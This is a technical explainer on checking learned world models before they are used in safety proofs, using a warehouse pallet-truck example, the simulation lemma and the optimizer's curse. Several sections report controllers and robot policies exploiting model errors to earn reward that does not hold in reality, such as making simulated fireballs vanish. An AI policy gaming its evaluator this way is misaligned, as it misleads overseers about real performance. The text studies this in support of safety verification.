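# Checking a learned world model in the states a new policy will reach

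## What a guarantee based on a world model leaves unchecked

A world model gives a probability distribution over what happens next for each situation and each action an agent might take there. Engineers use world models to plan, to train controllers away from the real machine, and to estimate how a controller will perform before running it. Some researchers also want to use them in safety proofs. If a controller provably avoids harm in the model, and the model matches the world, the controller avoids harm in the world too.

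The second condition is hard to check. Developers usually fit a world model to recordings of past behaviour, but a new controller behaves differently and can reach situations that the recordings hardly cover. To validate the model for a safety proof, developers have to check it in those situations.

### The basic terms, in a warehouse

For example, a company might want to run driverless pallet trucks and have two years of logs from human drivers operating the same trucks. The *state* is everything relevant at one moment: the truck's position, speed and load, the condition of the floor, and the people nearby. The *action* is a steering and throttle command, which the truck receives ten times a second. A *policy* is a rule that chooses an action, possibly at random, in each state; π(a|s) is the probability that policy π chooses action a in state s. The *behaviour policy* is the policy, or mixture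 of policies, that produced the data. Here it is the combined policy of the drivers, who were cautious and braked before every blind corner.

The company's engineers fit a world model M(s′|s,a) to the logs to approximate the real dynamics P(s′|s,a), which nobody knows exactly. They then use an optimiser to search for a policy that moves more pallets per hour, and it finds one that takes corners faster. This is the *target policy*, whose safety they want to verify.

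Running a policy produces a *rollout*, a sequence of states and actions. In reality, the probability of a particular rollout of n steps is

p(s₀, a₀, …, sₙ) = d₀(s₀) × ∏ π(aₜ|sₜ) P(sₜ₊₁|sₜ,aₜ), with t running from 0 to n−1,

where d₀ is the distribution of starting states. For a rollout inside the model, M takes the place of P. The *visitation distribution* records how often a policy meets each state-action pair over a run. As the formula makes plain, a change of policy changes this distribution even when the physics stays the same: a truck that brakes late arrives at the corner in a state that a truck that brakes early never enters. *Coverage* is the extent to which the data contain the pairs that the target policy visits.

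Last, the *one-step error* of the model at a pair (s,a) is the total variation distance between its prediction and the truth:

e(s,a) = ½ Σ |M(s′|s,a) − P(s′|s,a)|, summed over all next states s′.

The error runs from 0, where the model's distribution matches the real one, to 1, where the model assigns zero probability to everything that can really happen. If the model puts the chance of a skid at 1% and the real chance is 21%, the error there is at least 0.20.

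### The guaranteed-safe framework and its footnote

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known proposal for safety proofs of this kind. It defines a guaranteed-safe system as having three components besides the AI itself. The world model describes how the system's outputs affect its surroundings. The safety specification states mathematically which effects are acceptable. The verifier either proves that the system meets the specification or bounds the probability that it fails to, in both cases relative to the world model.

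The guarantee is relative to the world model. In the formal version, the specification assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pair of a policy and a world model, such as the probability that the truck completes a shift without hitting anyone. The verifier computes or bounds that number. The calculation doesn't involve the real warehouse, which comes in only through a separate requirement that the model should include every future effect relevant to the specification and, where feasible, err on the side of including too much. Someone has to establish by other means that the model meets this requirement.

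Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty. They rank world models from level 0, which is no model at all, to level 5, which needs no model because it requires safety in all possible worlds. Level 1 is a trained black-box simulator, like the one in the warehouse, level 3 is a causal model that human experts have fully audited, and level 4 is a verified abstraction of physical law. They warn that many machine learning methods tend to be confidently wrong in novel situations. Their general definition also lets a model return a set of distributions where its builders are unsure. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes world models with formal guarantees in its research agenda and describes sound ones as still challenging to construct.

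One argument for the framework is that testing alone cannot support a strong guarantee, because relying on a test means assuming that the test inputs resemble the inputs met in use. That argument is sound, and it applies equally to a learned world model, because the model's accuracy is also measured by testing it on some set of inputs.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that a proof can take the world model's unreliability into account, in reply to the possible objection that no model of a complicated world will ever be accurate enough. A footnote gives a simple example. Suppose there is reason to believe that the model is wrong with probability at most e per step over the first n steps. Then a policy that provably meets its specification for n steps in the model will meet it in reality with probability at least (1−e)ⁿ. This is because the chance of getting through all n steps without a model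 error is at least (1−e)ⁿ, and the proof applies to any run without model errors.

With e = 0.001 and n = 100, which is ten seconds of driving at ten commands a second, the formula gives 0.90. With n = 1,000, it gives 0.37. Before asking how errors add up over a run, or whether a better bound is available, we need to know in which states e was measured.

### Why held-out logs do not supply the number

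The usual way to test a predictive model is to fit it to part of the data and compare its predictions with the rest. The engineers might hold back a tenth of the logs and find that the model is accurate and well calibrated on them, so that, for example, about 5% of the events to which it gives a 5% chance occur. But these measures of accuracy and calibration are averages over the states that the human drivers visited.

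Some invented figures show how much this can hide. Suppose the model's average one-step error on the held-out logs is 0.001, and fast cornering makes up one in 100,000 of the logged steps. The model could be completely wrong about fast cornering, with an error of 1 every time, and this would add only 0.00001 to the average, too little to notice. Now suppose the target policy corners fast on one step in 20. The model's average error under that policy is then at least 0.05. If every step carries that risk, the result of the footnote's formula for 100 steps falls from 0.90 to less than 0.01, even though the model and its validation report haven't changed.

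Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020) describe the general problem in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, a tutorial on learning policies from fixed datasets. An error rate measured on one distribution carries no guarantee for inputs from outside it, and a planner or a new policy queries the model at states and actions that differ from those in the data. The optimiser adds to the problem by favouring places where the model errs in the policy's favour (model exploitation). *World Models Need Not Be Right to Rank Policies Right* (2026) notes that reinforcement learning has no direct analogue of a supervised validation set. Held-out photographs can stand in for next month's photographs if the same camera will take them, but a cautious driver's held-out shift is a poor stand-in for a shift by a fast machine. Holding out whole drivers or whole months instead of random moments helps somewhat, but if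 all the drivers braked at the corners, no split can test the model on corners taken without braking.

A second difficulty would remain even with more data of the same kind. *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes what usually follows an action in the logs from what would follow if someone set the action from outside. The second can be estimated from logs only if the relevant actions occur often enough and nothing missing from the record influenced both the drivers' choices and the outcomes. The warehouse logs could easily fail to meet that last condition. Suppose the drivers sped up in an aisle only when they could see that it was empty, and the logs contain speed but no camera images. High speed will then go with few collisions in the logs, and a model fitted to them will predict that speeding is safe. Testing on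 held-out logs won't expose the error, because the drivers sped up only in empty aisles there too.

The cautious-driver problem from the thought experiment also occurs in real driving models. *ReSim* (2025) reports that models trained only on expert logs consistently predict safe but inaccurate futures, and that they fail badly when given non-expert actions they have not seen. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026), from the University of Wisconsin–Madison, measured the effect on 100 dashcam scenes that each ended in a real crash involving the recording car. The researchers gave two existing video models, Vista and GEM, the view and the car's actual path from half a second before impact. Vista generated a collision in 9% of the scenes and GEM in 12%. In the rest, the generated car often left its prescribed path, or the gap to the other vehicle stopped closing. The same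 models looked fine on ordinary clips, where they generated false collisions in at most 2% of cases. The researchers also trained a model on both accident videos and routine driving, and it generated the collision in 86% of the crash scenes.

Some of that difference may reflect familiarity with the footage, since the test scenes came from the same collection as the new model's accident videos. A smaller experiment suggests that familiarity is not the whole explanation. The team drove a van towards a pedestrian dummy and used Vista and their own model, both new to these recordings, to choose between braking and driving on. Before the dummy moved, Vista led to the right choice every time. Once the dummy was crossing, Vista led to the right choice in 30% of the decisions, compared with 100% for the model that had seen accidents. There were only six trials, but a validation that covered only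 the part of each trial before the dummy moved would have ranked Vista first.

The direction of the error can change as well as its size. *WorldGym* (2025) tested a learned video model against LIBERO, a hand-built robot simulator that served as the ground truth. For a robot policy that had helped to produce the training data, the model was too gloomy: it put success at 69% where the true figure was 91%, and was low on the other three groups of tasks too. The researchers then added random noise to the policy's actions, which took it outside the data. With the least noise, true success was 9% and the model's estimate was 50%. With the most, true success was zero and the estimate 12%. Anyone who had measured the model's bias on the familiar policy and corrected for it would have raised these estimates and made them worse. (An AI judge scored success from the generated videos, so the figures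 mix its mistakes with those of the world model.)

The model in that experiment still ranked the noisy policies correctly. As *World Models Need Not Be Right to Rank Policies Right* points out, a model that underestimates every policy by the same amount ranks them perfectly. A correct ranking may be enough for choosing between two robot policies, but a safety specification sets an absolute limit, and the safer of two trucks may still exceed it.

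Developers do not yet test for this routinely. *GigaWorld-1* (2026), a project to build world models for evaluating robot policies, warns that accurate replay of recorded runs does not show that a model can evaluate a policy. Yu and colleagues looked at roughly forty recent works on world models for decision-making and found that many reported little beyond prediction of logged futures and final task success. Almost none compared predicted with real performance for a policy optimised against the model, which is the warehouse's situation.

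### Covered, thinly covered and absent

We can learn more from the old data about some parts of the target policy's trajectory than others, depending on which states it reaches.

Where the data cover a state well, held-out logs do their job. The trucks have rolled down straight, empty aisles at walking pace millions of times. If the engineers check 10,000 independent held-out steps of this kind and the truck never ends up outside the model's predicted range, they can say with 95% confidence that the true rate of such misses is below about 0.03%. (Consecutive steps of one drive are far from independent, so they need more records than the raw count suggests.)

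Where coverage is thin, there are only a few records to check the model against. For example, a few drivers in a hurry might have taken a loaded truck round a corner at speed only 12 times in two years. Even if the model predicted all 12 turns correctly, its true miss rate could be as high as 22% at the same level of confidence. Weighting those 12 records more heavily makes the estimate relevant to the target policy, but does not make up for having so few.

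Other states never appear in the logs, such as a full load at top speed on a wet ramp. For these states, the data are compatible with any one-step error from 0 to 1. The model will still return a prediction, but its stated confidence does not establish that the prediction is accurate. *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey by Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), notes that uncertainty estimates can also degrade when the data shift. Bounding the error requires either an assumption from outside the logs, such as a law of friction with known limits, or a new measurement on the ramp.

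The boundaries between these cases are partly a matter of judgement. Position and speed are continuous, so a truck practically never repeats a state exactly, and engineers have to decide which states count as alike. Grouping all left turns together, for example, can hide a lack of data on fast ones. Coverage also depends on both the policy and the dataset, so the model doesn't need to be validated on a wet ramp that the target policy never uses.

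### What a successful validation delivers

A good result would be a bound on the model's error in the states the target policy reaches. For the warehouse, the bound might be a chance of model error of at most 0.0002 at each step, with 95% confidence, on runs of up to 600 steps from the loading bays. This gives a valid e for the footnote's formula, which then yields a probability of at least 0.89 that a policy proved safe for one minute is safe in reality. That probability is much too low for a truck that works among people, which is useful for the company to know.

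The validation report should identify where no bound exists. A finding such as "We have no bound for loaded turns above two metres per second, and the policy makes such turns on 5% of its steps in the model" is useful because the company can then cap the speed, pay for trials on a closed floor, or decline to deploy. The states, actions and horizons in which the model has passed a sufficient check form the *validated region*, and a proof applies only to behaviour that stays inside it. Wang and colleagues state more generally that formal guarantees hold only under the assumptions made about states, dynamics, uncertainty and disturbances.

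The engineers first calculate how one-step error affects the safety bound. They then search for exploits, compare the policy's states with the data, and estimate the model's error by reweighting old records. For whatever remains unknown, they assume the worst or collect new data. Finally, they test their conclusion with a few real runs, state its limits, and set up monitoring to detect when the truck crosses them.

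## How one-step errors add up to an error in the safety bound

Suppose a verifier has proved that, in the model, the new truck policy causes harm within T steps with probability at most 0.01. To bound the probability of harm in the real warehouse, the engineers also need a limit on how far it can differ from the probability in the model. They can get this limit by replacing the model with the real warehouse one step at a time and adding up how much each replacement can change the probability of harm.

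### Replacing one step at a time

The probability of harm within T steps is p_M when the model supplies the next states and p_P when the world does. The policy and the starting states are the same in both cases. We assume the state includes a mark that appears when harm occurs and then stays, so the last state of a run shows whether the run was safe.

Now consider mixed runs, in which the model supplies the first j transitions and the world supplies the rest. With T = 3 the possibilities are PPP, MPP, MMP and MMM, and each differs from its neighbour in one letter. If W(j) is the probability of harm with j model steps, then W(0) = p_P, W(T) = p_M, and

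p_M − p_P = [W(1) − W(0)] + [W(2) − W(1)] + … + [W(T) − W(T−1)].

The intermediate terms cancel, which is why mathematicians call this a telescoping sum. Each bracket is easy to bound. The runs behind W(j+1) and W(j) reach step j with the same probabilities, because the model has produced everything up to that point. They then differ in a single transition, after which both continue in the world. Let g(s′) be the real probability that a run which has just arrived in s′ ends in harm by step T. Then

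W(j+1) − W(j) = E[ Σ (M(s′|s,a) − P(s′|s,a)) g(s′) ],

where the sum covers all next states s′, and E averages over the pairs (s,a) that the target policy reaches at step j in the model. Since g lies between 0 and 1, the sum cannot be larger in size than the one-step error e(s,a). Adding the brackets gives

|p_M − p_P| ≤ Σ E[e(sₜ,aₜ)], with t running from 0 to T−1.

The right-hand side is T times the model's average one-step error under the target policy's visitation distribution. *MOPO* (2020), a method for learning policies from fixed datasets, relies on the same argument, with reward in place of harm.

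Ahmed and Khalil (2026), in *Memphis*, reach a bound of this form by another route that may be easier to picture. The real and simulated processes run side by side from the same start and receive the same action for as long as they agree. The two next states can be drawn jointly so that they differ with probability exactly e(s,a). The two runs can end differently only if they have separated at some step, and the chance of that is at most the sum of the chances of separating at each step.

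The bound needs extra terms if the model is wrong about more than transitions. *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) adds the total variation distance between the real and simulated distributions of starting states, which would matter if real trucks sometimes started from a bay missing from the simulator. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) adds a term for mistakes in scoring the outcome. A warehouse simulator would need this term if a second learned model, like the AI judge in the WorldGym experiment, decided which simulated runs count as collisions.

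### Weights from the model, errors from the world

The averages in this bound are over the model's own rollouts of the target policy, so the engineers can find each state-action pair's weight before deployment by running the policy in the model as often as they like. They need real data, or outside knowledge such as a physical law, to find the errors, because e(s,a) contains the real dynamics P, which rollouts in the model cannot reveal.

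The bound holds even when the weights come from a model whose accuracy is in doubt. Suppose the model wrongly predicts that a truck never slides from a certain corner onto the ramp beside it. Its rollouts then never reach the ramp, so the ramp gets no weight, although real trucks end up there. The bound still accounts for the mistake because it includes the model's error at the corner, where the prediction first goes wrong. But the engineers benefit from this only if they have measured the error at the corner.

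The replacement also works in the opposite order, with the real world supplying the first steps and the model the rest. *Algorithmic Framework for Model-based Deep Reinforcement Learning with Theoretical Guarantees* (2018) uses this order, so its averages are over real runs of the target policy. Both versions are valid, but computing the weights in this one requires running the policy in the real world.

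Deriving the bound is much easier than estimating the errors it depends on. For Memphis, a simulated task in which a language model plays two workers and the shops of Cairo, based on an AI agent's real attempt to have lamps made there, Ahmed and Khalil do not estimate the one-step errors, so they state that their bound gives no numerical guarantee. They do separate the error by cause. Some of it arises because the simulator departs from the facts it was given. Audits can catch this error, but more real runs would not fix it. Some comes from having seen a situation only a few times, and it shrinks as observations accumulate. The rest comes from situations the workers never observed, and none of Ahmed and Khalil's checks measures it.

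### The simulation lemma and its tight form

Reinforcement learning researchers usually state the result for a discounted total cost. Each step has a cost between 0 and 1, and a cost t steps ahead is multiplied by γᵗ, where γ is slightly below 1. The total is therefore at most 1/(1−γ), which is also roughly the number of future steps that contribute much to it.

Kearns and Singh (2002), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, proved the original version and named it the simulation lemma. They were designing an algorithm that explores an unknown environment, and needed to know when it had visited a state often enough for its estimates there to be reliable. The lemma says that if the model's transition probabilities and payoffs are within a tolerance of their true values for every state and action, its prediction of any policy's discounted return is within ε of the truth.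 The tolerance is of the order of (ε/(N T G))², where N is the number of states, T the horizon and G the largest possible return, so a model with a thousand times as many states has to be a million times as accurate.

Later versions measure the error by total variation and drop the dependence on N. If e is the largest one-step error at any state-action pair, and the costs themselves are known exactly, the model's discounted cost is off by at most

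γe/(1−γ)².

One factor of 1/(1−γ) appears because the model can go wrong at every step, and the other because a single mistake can affect the cost of every later step. For an accident that counts only once, the second factor disappears, since the probability of harm cannot exceed 1. Tangri and Calliess give the discounted form for a single policy, replacing the largest error anywhere with the average error over the states that this policy visits in the simulator.

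Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, show that the usual form is often far too large. It allows the model to misplace a fresh share of probability at every step, until it has misplaced more than the whole. They keep track instead of the probability that the two processes still have in common. If the one-step error is at most e in every state, at least (1−e)ᵗ of it remains after t steps. The probabilities of harm within T steps then differ by at most 1 − (1−e)ᵀ, which matches the formula in Dalrymple and colleagues' footnote. For discounted costs, the bound becomes

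1/(1−γ) − 1/(1−γ(1−e)).

With γ = 0.99 and e = 0.01, the total cost can be at most 100. The usual lemma bounds the error in that total by 99, which is nearly useless, and the tight form bounds it by about 50.

No bound that uses only e and γ can improve on this form, because Lobel and Parr construct a case that reaches it. In a warehouse version of their case, a truck stays forever in an aisle where every step carries a penalty of 1, but the model gives it a chance e at each step of moving to an aisle with no penalty. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes that progress has to come from training models differently, not from sharper analysis of the gap. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) uses the tight form to calculate how far ahead one can plan before a model may seriously misrank two policies.

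The product (1−e)ᵀ requires e to limit the error in every state, and it can fail when e is only an average. Suppose a run takes five steps along one of five equally likely aisles. The model is completely wrong at step 1 in aisle 1, at step 2 in aisle 2, and so on, and is right everywhere else. The average error at each step is 0.2, so the product would limit the gap to 1 − 0.8⁵ = 0.67. But every run meets an error, so the gap can be as large as 1, which is the limit the sum gives. The two limits are close when the total is small. For example, 600 steps at 0.0002 give 0.12 by the sum and 0.11 by the product. Engineers who have measured only an average should still use the sum.

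### Which average to take

A bound that uses the largest error over all states and actions needs no average, but it is nearly always useless for a model learned from data. The logs don't rule out an error of 1 on the wet ramp, so the bound allows the two probabilities to differ by as much as 1, even for a policy that never goes near the ramp. *Deep SPI* (Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke, 2025) calls error limits over all state-action pairs intractable when the inputs are high-dimensional. The average error on the logs doesn't work either, because the derivation requires an average over the target policy's states.

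A small example with invented numbers shows the difference. The trucks' driving falls into three regions, each treated as a single state-action pair. A step is now a whole manoeuvre, such as taking a corner, instead of a tenth of a second. Every manoeuvre has one of four outcomes: the truck holds its line, drifts wide, skids or tips over. The log contains 100,000 transitions.

| Region | Logged transitions | Share of the target policy's steps | One-step error of the model |
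| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A: slow driving | 99,900 | 68% | 0.01 |
| B: fast, loaded cornering | 100 | 30% | 0.4 |
| C: fast driving on the wet ramp | 0 | 2% | unknown (0 to 1) |

In region B the model gives the four outcomes probabilities of 90%, 7%, 2% and 1%, while the real figures are 50%, 30%, 15% and 5%. Half the sum of the differences is 0.4. (The real engineers would not know the true figures. They would have to estimate them from the 100 records, with a margin for chance.)

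On the log, the average error is

0.999 × 0.01 + 0.001 × 0.4 ≈ 0.010.

Under the target policy it is

0.68 × 0.01 + 0.30 × 0.4 + 0.02 × e_C = 0.127 + 0.02 × e_C,

where e_C is the unknown error in region C. The average therefore lies between 0.127 and 0.147. Over five steps, the log average would suggest that the model's probability of harm is off by at most about 0.05. The correct limit is between 0.63 and 0.73, depending on C, and since nobody knows C the engineers have to use 0.73. If the verifier has proved a probability of harm of at most 0.01 in the model, the real probability could be as high as 0.74. By the eighth step even the lower figure passes 1, and the bound has nothing left to say.

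The engineers can also use the calculation to decide what to work on first. Region B, the fast corners, contributes 0.12 to the average, which is more than four-fifths of it even if the model is completely wrong about C. Another 100,000 transitions from the human drivers would consist almost entirely of slow driving, which contributes less than 0.01. Removing all uncertainty about the ramp would lower the average by at most 0.02 and the five-step bound by at most 0.10. That reduction is well worth having in a safety case, but most of the gap would remain until the engineers improved the model's predictions for fast corners.

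### Errors that do not matter and errors that cancel

The bound of 0.73 is a worst case, and the actual error in the model's answer can be smaller. The derivation used the worst possible values for g, the real risk that follows each outcome, and added up the sizes of the errors while ignoring their signs. *Guardian-regularized Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning for Smart Weaning of Mechanical Circulatory Devices* (2025), which concerns patients coming off heart pumps, gives the exact equation from *MOPO* before taking absolute values. Each error in that equation keeps its sign and is weighted by its effect on what happens later.

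The effect on the warehouse example is large. Suppose the specification forbids only tipping over, and a truck that drifts or skids always recovers and faces the same risk afterwards as one that held its line. Then errors in how the model divides probability among drifting, skidding and holding the line don't matter. The only relevant error in region B is the gap between a 1% and a 5% chance of tipping, which is at most 0.04 instead of 0.4. The five-step bound falls to between 0.09 and 0.19, and the ramp, which had looked minor, could now account for about half of it. But the assumption about recovery could be wrong, because a truck that drifts wide may meet someone walking along the edge of the aisle.

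Total variation can be as large for a tiny error in a continuous quantity as for a big one. If a truck stops at exactly 2.000 metres and the model predicts exactly 2.001, the one-step error is 1, the same as if the model had put the truck in another building. Grouping outcomes, as the example does, avoids this. Another remedy is to specify a set of functions that is certain to include the true future risk, and to measure how far the model's error could shift the average of any function in the set. The heart-pump work sets out this method in general form. If the set contains only risks that change slowly with position, a one-millimetre error shifts the average very little.

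Using the true future risk would be better still, but the engineers don't have it before deployment. In the exact answer, either g is the risk in the real world and the averages run over the model's rollouts, or g is the risk in the model, which the engineers can compute, and the averages run over real runs. Either way, part of the answer depends on running the new policy for real, so the bound assumes the worst about that part.

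The bound counts overestimates and underestimates of the danger equally, although only underestimates can make a proof of safety fail. Overestimates make the proof harder to obtain. The bound also doesn't let errors in opposite directions cancel. Suppose the model understates the chance of tipping by 0.04 on right turns and overstates it by 0.04 on left turns, and the policy makes equal numbers of each. The two errors cancel in the average risk of a single turn, so the model gives the correct overall risk, but the bound still allows for a gap of 0.04.

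Engineers who knew this could correctly claim the credit only for policies that turn left and right equally often. A search for better policies in this model would favour right turns, because the model underestimates their risk.

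## Why optimisation finds the model's mistakes, and how to use this as a test

The search favours right turns because it compares policies only by their predicted results. If every turn has a 5% chance of tipping but the model predicts 1% for right turns, the predicted risk falls from 5% towards 1% as the search replaces left turns with right turns, while the real risk stays at 5%. The model does not change during the search, and checking it on the old policies would not have revealed the error.

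### The optimiser's curse

The errors don't have to be systematic. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) studies decisions in which someone estimates the value of several options and chooses the one with the highest estimate. Even if every estimate is right on average, the chosen option's estimate is too high on average, because an upward error makes an option more likely to be chosen.

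For example, suppose the engineers have 1,000 candidate policies, each with a true 5% chance of an accident per month. The model's estimates scatter around 5%, with independent, normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of one percentage point. If the engineers compare three of these policies, the lowest estimate averages 4.2%. Among 100 it averages 2.5%, and among all 1,000 it averages 1.8%, although the true risk of the policy with the lowest estimate is always 5%.

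A verifier doesn't solve this if the engineers keep trying until something passes. If the specification allows a 2% chance of an accident, each of these policies has only about one chance in 740 of scoring below that limit. But if the engineers submit all 1,000, the chance that at least one passes is about 74%. The proof for that policy can still be correct about the model.

The search also favours unfamiliar behaviour, because the model's errors are larger there. Suppose 900 of the candidates stay close to the logged driving, where the errors have a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points, and the other 100 go where there is little data and the standard deviation is 1 point. The lowest estimate averages 4.4% in the familiar group and 2.5% in the unfamiliar one, so the search almost always picks one of the 100.

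The expected disappointment shrinks as the options' true values lie further apart, as Smith and Winkler (2007) confirm in a correction to the paper's simulated figures. For the disappointment that remains, Smith and Winkler recommend a Bayesian adjustment, which moves each estimate towards the value expected beforehand, and moves it further the noisier the estimate is. If the policies' true risks also varied around 5% with a standard deviation of one point, the right adjustment would move each estimate halfway to 5%, so an estimate of 1.8% would become 3.4%. But the engineers need to know how noisy the estimates are, and they have no records that would show this for a policy that uses the wet ramp.

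Picking from a list is also a mild form of optimisation. A training algorithm changes a policy in small steps and keeps the changes that raise the policy's score, so it can gradually steer the policy to the states where the model's error is largest. The finished policy can then return to those states in every run.

### A game without fireballs

*World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) gave a well-known early demonstration. It used a level of VizDoom, a research platform based on the video game Doom. In this level, monsters across a room shoot fireballs that the player has to dodge. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100, and an average above 750 counts as solving the level.

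"World Models" (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) fitted a world model to 10,000 games played with random actions. One network compressed each frame into 64 numbers. Another predicted a distribution over the next frame's 64 numbers, and whether the player would die. The paper then trained a controller with only 1,088 parameters entirely inside this model, rewarding it for survival.

In early experiments, the controller learned movements that in some runs kept the model's monsters from shooting at all. If a fireball did begin to form, the controller could make it vanish by moving in a certain way. Neither trick works in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber point out that such tricks were easier to find because the controller received the prediction network's internal memory as an input, which is like giving a player access to the inside of the game engine.

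They then varied the model's temperature, a setting that controls how often it samples less likely continuations. For each temperature, they trained a controller in the model and played 100 real games with that controller.

| Temperature | Average score in the model | Average score in the real game |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
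| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

Random play scored 210 in the real game, so at the two lowest temperatures training produced controllers that were almost perfect in the model but no better than random in the real game. More noise made the tricks less dependable, so the controller had to learn to dodge. At temperature 1.15, the model was harder than the real game. At 1.30, the controller learned a more cautious strategy with a lower average score.

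At temperature 0.10, the model's monsters never fired, whatever the controller did, because the sampling never reached the less likely branch in which a fireball forms. The row for 0.10 therefore doesn't really show a clever exploit, and running almost any policy in the model would have revealed the problem. The other error, vanishing fireballs, is harder to catch because it occurs only when a policy makes the right movements.

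Adding noise is a limited remedy for a safety case. It brings back only outcomes to which the model already gives some probability, such as the fireballs, which were in the training data. If the warehouse model gives no probability to a slide on the ramp, sampling its unlikely outcomes more often won't produce one. The table also shows that finding the best temperature requires scores from the real game.

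### How general the problem is

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* gives a mathematical account. Write J_M(π) for the total discounted reward of policy π in the model, and J_P(π) for its total in the world. The model is exploitable if there are two policies π and π′ with

J_M(π) > J_M(π′) and J_P(π′) > J_P(π).

The model ranks the two policies in the wrong order, so someone who trusts it would give up the better policy for the worse one.

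The main theorem guarantees that a reversed pair exists under three conditions. The available policies must include an open set, meaning some policy together with every sufficiently small change to its action probabilities. Neither the model nor the world can be trivial, which would mean giving every policy the same total reward. The two also can't be equivalent, which would mean ranking all policies identically.

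The theorem rules out a coarse model that fails to distinguish some policies but is always right about the ones it does distinguish. This doesn't follow from the assumption that the rankings differ, because rankings can differ through ties alone.

The proof uses the fact that total reward is a smooth function of the action probabilities (a ratio of two polynomials). At any policy, the model and the world each have a direction of change that raises the reward fastest. If these directions differ, some small change to the policy raises the reward in the model and lowers it in the world, which gives a reversed pair. If they agree throughout an open set, they agree at all policies, because total reward is a function of this kind, and the model and the world are then equivalent.

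Restricting the search to good policies doesn't help, because the theorem still holds for the set of policies within any fixed margin of the best one. It also holds for nearly deterministic policies, but it doesn't cover a finite list of policies. An earlier theorem guarantees that, apart from degenerate cases, some flawed reward functions never reverse the ranking of any two policies on a finite list. The paper finds no matching guarantee for flawed world models.

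The result is less alarming for a safety case than it sounds, because the proof uses arbitrarily small changes to a policy, so the reversal can be arbitrarily small too. The model might rank braking 3.00 metres before a corner above braking at 3.01 metres, when braking at 3.01 metres is better by a negligible number of pallets. The paper says that small, rare reversals are unlikely to matter for safety. The theorem also assumes finitely many states and actions, while a truck's position and speed are continuous.

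A reversed pair doesn't imply a false safety proof. A model that overstates every danger by varying amounts may reverse many pairs, but a policy that meets its safety limit in that model also meets it in reality. Nor does a correct ranking show that a truck meets an absolute limit.

### The safe horizon

To exclude the trivial reversals, the paper introduces a tolerance ε. A reversal now counts only if the model prefers one policy by more than ε and the world prefers the other by more than ε. Let δ be the largest one-step error at any state-action pair, and let the reward at each step lie between 0 and 1. No such reversal is possible as long as the effective horizon, 1/(1−γ), is at most

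H(ε,δ) = ½ [1 + ε + √((1−ε)² + 4ε/δ)].

This follows from the tight form of the simulation lemma. For an effective horizon h, the lemma limits the model's error about any one policy to h − h/(1+(h−1)δ). If the model rates one policy higher than another by more than ε, but the other is better in the world by more than ε, the model's errors on the two policies must add up to more than 2ε, so at least one exceeds ε. H is the horizon at which the lemma's limit reaches ε.

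With δ = 0.01 and ε = 1, the formula gives ½ (2 + √400) = 11 steps. Putting 11 steps into the lemma's limit gives 11 − 11/1.1 = 1, which is exactly the tolerance. The paper's rougher rule, √(ε/δ), gives 10 steps.

At ten commands a second, 11 steps is 1.1 seconds of driving. The tolerance of 1 is not especially strict, since it is about a tenth of the largest possible total reward over that horizon. To plan a minute ahead, or 600 steps, with the same tolerance, the engineers would need a largest one-step error of about 0.000003. With a tolerance of a tenth of the new maximum reward, they would need about 0.0002. If the error on the wet ramp is 1, the safe horizon is only 1 + ε, which is two steps at a tolerance of 1.

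The bound is tight because some pair of models reaches it, but the reversal for a particular model may be much smaller. The paper compares the bound with the actual reversals in some three-state examples with an effective horizon of 10. In one, the largest one-step error was 0.81 and the bound allowed a reversal of up to 8.79, but the actual reversal was 0.66. In another, the largest error was 0.64 and the bound was 8.52, but the actual reversal was 4.35. The model with the larger error was much less exploitable, so engineers have to try exploiting their own model to find out how exploitable it is.

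### Robot policies trained in video models

Robotics researchers have met the same problem when training policies inside learned video models. *WoVR* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) starts with a policy that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements of a robot arm. A world model generates a video of what those movements would do, and a separate network estimates from the generated frames whether the task succeeded. The policy can therefore receive a reward for a grasp that succeeds in the video but would fail on the real robot.

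They reduced the problem in two main ways. First, they started some of the generated runs shortly before the point where the policy tended to fail, so that the model generated fewer frames and accumulated fewer errors before reaching it. Second, after a round of training, they ran the changed policy in the real environment and refitted the world model to the results.

The main experiment used the LIBERO simulator as the real environment and allowed 2,500 runs for each group of ten tasks. The initial policy was trained on one demonstration per task and succeeded 40.5% of the time on average over four groups. After training with the new method, it succeeded 69.5% of the time. Reinforcement learning directly in LIBERO, with the same number of runs, reached 44.6%. WMPO, an earlier method that trained the policy in a video model but never refitted that model to the new policy, reached 50.9%.

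A comparison on two of the groups shows how much it matters which policy supplies the data:

| Runs used to fit the world model | Success of the trained policy in LIBERO |
| --- | --- |
| 1,500 from the old policy | 75.8% |
| 2,500 from the old policy | 77.5% |
| 1,500 from the old policy and 1,000 from the new one | 82.5% |

An extra 1,000 runs of the old policy added 1.7 points, compared with 6.7 for 1,000 runs of the new policy. The training curves fit this. Before the refit, success in the video model could keep rising while success in LIBERO lagged behind, so the video model's curve alone would have shown steady progress. After the refit, the two curves moved closer together.

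The improvement carried over to physical robots, each tested with 90 trials per method. Success rose from 51.1% to 80.0% on a Franka arm, and from 15.5% to 28.9% on a less precise AgileX arm.

These results also count against the most pessimistic reading of the theorem. Even the world model fitted only to the old policy's 1,500 runs raised success from 50.0% to 75.8% on those two groups. A policy can learn some tricks that work only in the model and still improve overall. But this improvement doesn't show that the model's predictions were accurate, which a safety proof requires.

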